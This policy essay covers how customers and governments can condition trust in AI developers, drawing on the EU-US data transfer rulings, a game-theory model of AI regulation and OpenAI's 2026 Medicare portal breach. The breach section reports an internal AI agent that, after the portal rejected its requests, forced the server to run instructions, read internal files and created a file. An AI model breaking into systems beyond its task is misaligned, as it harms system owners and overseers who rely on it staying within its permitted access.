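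The developer should have a chance to answer because it may know something the customer doesn't, and because tests produce false alarms. One odd result is reason to ask the developer about it, but not to suspend the product. The customer should still set a deadline and count a failure to reply against the developer, as European judges may when a state doesn't answer questions about its prisons or courts.

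A developer that apologises or promises a repair has not yet shown that the repair works. After a suspension, the customer should bring the model back for low-risk uses first. Someone whose budget does not benefit from the model's return should make that decision.

### How Europe withdrew its trust in American data protection

The European Union has twice had to stop relying on the United States to protect personal data. Under EU law, the European Commission can find that a foreign country protects data adequately. Companies can then rely on that finding to send data there, without checking the country's laws themselves.

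The first arrangement, Safe Harbour, began in 2000. American companies declared that they followed a set of privacy principles, and the FTC could act against those that did not. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed how much data American intelligence agencies collected, and an Austrian law student, Max Schrems, complained about Facebook's transfers.

In October 2015, in *Schrems I*, the EU's Court of Justice annulled the decision behind Safe Harbour. The judges held that a foreign country's data protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. They also held that the Commission must check whether its finding is still justified, both periodically and whenever evidence raises a doubt, which is close to combining an expiry date with a list of triggers.

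The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, nine months later. The United States made stronger promises about surveillance and appointed an ombudsperson to hear complaints. The Commission reviewed the arrangement every year from 2017 to 2019 and always found the protection adequate. In July 2020, in *Schrems II*, the judges annulled that decision too, because American surveillance went further than strictly necessary and the ombudsperson could not give binding orders to the intelligence agencies. The Commission had wanted the arrangement to continue, and its regular reviews had done little to reveal these problems.

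The current arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023. President Joe Biden had ordered new limits on surveillance and created a review body whose decisions bind the agencies. This answered an objection in *Schrems II*. But as Scott (2026) points out in *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying*, the protection depends on an executive order instead of legislation, and a later president could revoke it. Customers of an AI developer that can rewrite its own safety policy face a similar problem.

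Philippe Latombe, a French politician, challenged the new decision. The EU's General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, upheld it in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). The General Court judged the law as it stood in 2023 and noted that the Commission could suspend, amend or repeal its decision, or limit its scope, if American law changed. Latombe appealed, and Scott wrote in May 2026 that the Court of Justice would not hear the arguments before the end of the year.

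American law has since changed. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court decided that the FTC may no longer be independent of the president, according to *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* by noyb, the privacy group Schrems founded. The group expects major consequences for the transfers. Officials from both governments said in November that the ruling did not threaten the framework, Duball (2026) reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*. The officials may be right, but both governments want the transfers to continue, and noyb has campaigned against the transfers for years. The ruling is a clear reason for a new review by someone with less at stake.

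### Why Europe kept renewing its trust

The main reason is probably the cost of leaving. Thousands of companies rely on the framework, and the American official who runs it says "a lot" of a $9.8 trillion economic relationship depends on transferring data. That figure doesn't measure what Europe would lose without the framework, but the loss would certainly be large, and much of it would fall on European companies that had done nothing wrong.

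After each annulment, companies could also keep transferring data by using standard contracts in which the recipient promises to protect it. In May 2023, the Irish regulator ordered Facebook's owner, Meta, to stop sending European users' data to the United States, and gave it five months to comply. The Commission approved the new framework before that deadline, so Meta never had to stop.

Most of those who gained from the transfers did not bear the risk. A company saves money immediately, whereas someone whose messages an intelligence agency reads may never find out. A private complainant and a court that could overrule the Commission ended Safe Harbour after 15 years and Privacy Shield after four. The Commission and the companies had left both in place.

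Renewing reliance was sometimes reasonable, because the United States offered more protection each time, and a partner that fixes the fault that ended reliance deserves to be reconsidered. A hospital can apply this lesson by letting a patient-safety committee suspend an AI model without the purchasing manager's consent. Before the hospital uses the model again, it should also require the developer to address the specific reason for the suspension.

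### What a relying party can do without a penalty

When no court can impose a fine, a relying party can use its money, its contract or publicity to put pressure on the developer. Its influence depends partly on whether that pressure would hurt the developer more than the relying party.

| Lever | Who holds it | Cost of using it | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Governments and other large buyers | Low before signing; high once staff depend on the product | Large if many agencies act together |
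| Insurance | Insurers | Usually one lost premium | Large if the developer needs the policy; small if only its customers do |
| Customer contracts | Customers able to negotiate | Legal fees, and perhaps a higher price | Moderate: leaving becomes cheaper for the customer |
| Publication | Anyone who knows the facts | Low in money, but may cost future access or reveal a security flaw | Uncertain: depends on who pays attention |

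A typical customer has little influence alone. Suppose a hospital pays $1 million a year to a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion. Leaving would cost the hospital $2 million and the developer 0.002% of its revenue. If 1,000 such hospitals bought through one group, the group could threaten to withdraw 2% of the developer's revenue, and the developer would probably take the group's questions more seriously.

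Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence. This works best at the tender stage, when the buyer can still choose another product. A government that waits until thousands of officials use a model may be too dependent on it to cancel the contract.

Insurance puts little pressure on an AI developer if the customer holds the policy. An insurer that distrusts a model can exclude it from a hospital's policy, which leaves the hospital without cover while the developer keeps the sale. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments buying AI require frontier developers themselves to hold explicit cover for AI risks. A developer that no insurer trusted could then lose public contracts. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, because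 neither developers nor customers can plan until they know what insurers will cover.

A contract is most useful for making it easier to stop relying on a developer. A customer can ask for notice of incidents within 72 hours, continued access to an older model version, and the right to leave without paying for the rest of the term. Customers too small to negotiate depend more on what developers publish and on the terms that larger buyers obtain.

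### A game about conditional trust

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, use game theory to study whether cautious users can make AI safer. Their model has groups of users, AI creators and regulators. In each round, one user, one creator and one regulator meet.

- The user adopts the AI system or refuses it.
- The creator pays extra to make the system safe, or cuts corners.
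- The regulator pays to enforce the rules, or saves the money.

Players tend to copy members of their own group who are doing better, so no one in the model has to be perfectly rational. Regulators receive funding only when users adopt AI. An unsafe system may still give users some benefit, or it may harm them.

For a creator, safety pays only if

*u* × *x* × *z* > *c*,

where *u* is the penalty for an unsafe system, *x* the share of users who adopt AI, *z* the share of regulators who enforce the rules, and *c* the extra cost of safety. In the paper's examples, the penalty is 1.5 and safety costs 0.5, so *x* × *z* must be more than one third.

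In the basic version, a regulator always does better by not spending money on enforcement, so both enforcement and safety disappear. Users then refuse unsafe AI if it would harm them, but adopt it if it still has some benefit.

Rewarding regulators who catch unsafe developers helps only partly. When enforcement gets most developers to build safe systems, regulators have few violators left to catch, so they enforce less and unsafe systems return. In some simulations, this cycle repeats indefinitely.

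Conditional trust, where users know each regulator's reputation and adopt AI only if the regulator enforces the rules, worked better. A regulator that doesn't enforce them loses its funding, which is 4 in the examples. If enforcement costs 0.5, regulators enforce the rules, creators make safe systems and users adopt them. If enforcement costs 5, it costs more than the funding it would secure, and trust never develops in the cases where unsafe AI would harm users.

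Customers of AI developers could apply the same idea to verifiers by refusing reports from lenient ones. But in the model, if the penalty *u* is zero, the left side of the condition is also zero and no creator invests in safety, however careful users are. The users also judge only regulators, not creators, so the result does not show that customers can replace the law by withdrawing their trust.

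A small extension shows what that would take. Suppose customers discover a fraction *d* of unsafe systems and a fraction *w* of customers then leave. A sale is worth 4 to the creator in the paper's examples, so safety pays without a fine if

*d* × *w* × 4 > 0.5,

which means that *d* × *w* must be above 12.5%. If customers discover half of the unsafe systems but only a tenth of them leave, the product is 5% and cutting corners still pays. If half of them leave, it is 25% and safety pays. Customers who can't afford to switch therefore weaken the protection of everyone else.

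Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out much of the race between AI companies and doesn't let users choose among AI systems. They also haven't tested its predictions against real behaviour. The model is more useful for showing which conditions matter than for estimating how many customers would have to leave in practice.

### OpenAI's late report to Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI told the government in September. The dates below are in Australian time and come mainly from emails and messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

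| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
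| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

The agent was internal and lacked the safeguards that OpenAI normally puts on its public models. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of a test. When the portal rejected some of its requests, the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI wrote that its review found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

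Australia had to decide whether to act on OpenAI's account of what this agent had done, so the steps for a doubtful attestation apply fairly well, even though Australia had not bought the agent.

Australia's signals intelligence agency began by contacting OpenAI with questions on 16 September. According to WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), the minister responsible said the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had done until the briefing on 22 September.

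TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts the total delay at 84 days and says that OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, so OpenAI knew for about a month before it sent the email. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI told the government it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". That could explain why a full report took a month, but not why OpenAI didn't send a short warning in August, while the vulnerability was still open. Services Australia took the portal offline within hours of confirming the problem, so even a brief message might have led it to do so weeks earlier.

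The government was slow too. OpenAI had written to a public tip inbox that staff checked once a day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A relying party should give developers an emergency contact in advance.

Services Australia also rechecked OpenAI's account by searching its own logs. It could not be sure the logs would show everything, since its systems had failed to detect the breach in June. On 18 September, four days before the briefing, a document for ministers already stated, in words close to OpenAI's own, that there was no evidence of access to patient records. Officials should have marked that conclusion as provisional.

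Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said in September that the agent's contacts with three other public bodies appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. This early statement also needed an update because, according to the later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

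For a bank that uses OpenAI's products, the breach is only weak evidence about the safeguards on those products, because the internal agent didn't have them. The delay in reporting the breach is more relevant. If the bank had planned to suspend a product within a day of any serious incident, but relied on OpenAI to report it, the bank would have acted about 85 days after this one. It should stop treating silence from OpenAI as evidence that nothing has gone wrong, bring its expiry dates forward and do more of its own monitoring. It might also restrict uses in which an undetected incident could do great damage during a similar delay.

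This evidence does not justify ending all reliance. OpenAI found the breach itself, in a review that covered "billions" of runs, and gave Australia details of a vulnerability that the government had missed. Customers should respond more sharply to the month of silence after the discovery than to the breach, so that companies still have a reason to look for incidents.

OpenAI responded to the criticism by apologising and announcing an Australian task force, as The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported. In October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that extra monitoring now let staff stop training if a model used the internet improperly. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) adds that he supported mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

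OpenAI had also introduced a timetable for public disclosure in September, allowing six business days for incidents that are ready to disclose and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. If the 12-day limit had applied from 12 August, the public would have learned of the Medicare breach by 28 August. Before relying fully on OpenAI's notices again, a customer should wait until the company has met the timetable for several later incidents and someone outside it has confirmed when OpenAI discovered each one. The independent experts that the inquiry proposed placing inside leading AI companies could confirm those dates.

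The government mostly responded by planning new law. On 10 November it accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident but did not publish the full review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes plans for a regulator that could penalise companies that fail to report incidents quickly or refuse independent checks of their models. Officials will also consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. The federal police had not opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI because nobody had formally reported a crime.

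Reports of the November announcement differ on how firm the reporting duty is. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says reporting will be mandatory. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation, which asks the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it creates no duty and sets no start date. The government expects to introduce its AI standards in parliament in 2027, so until then Australia will still depend largely on developers' willingness to report.

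Under Australia's planned standards, companies that report on time are expected to receive some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If late reports get no protection, a company in OpenAI's position would have a reason to send the short warning in August.

Australia may still find it hard to be strict. The government wants AI companies to train models in the country because it believes this would give it more "access and influence". The more it values their presence, the more it would lose by driving them away, as the EU found with American data companies. The parliamentary inquiry suggested using the companies' interest in Australia to bargain for early access to new models. Companies could train models there only if they gave its security agencies that access. This condition will be easiest to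 impose before the companies have built their data centres.
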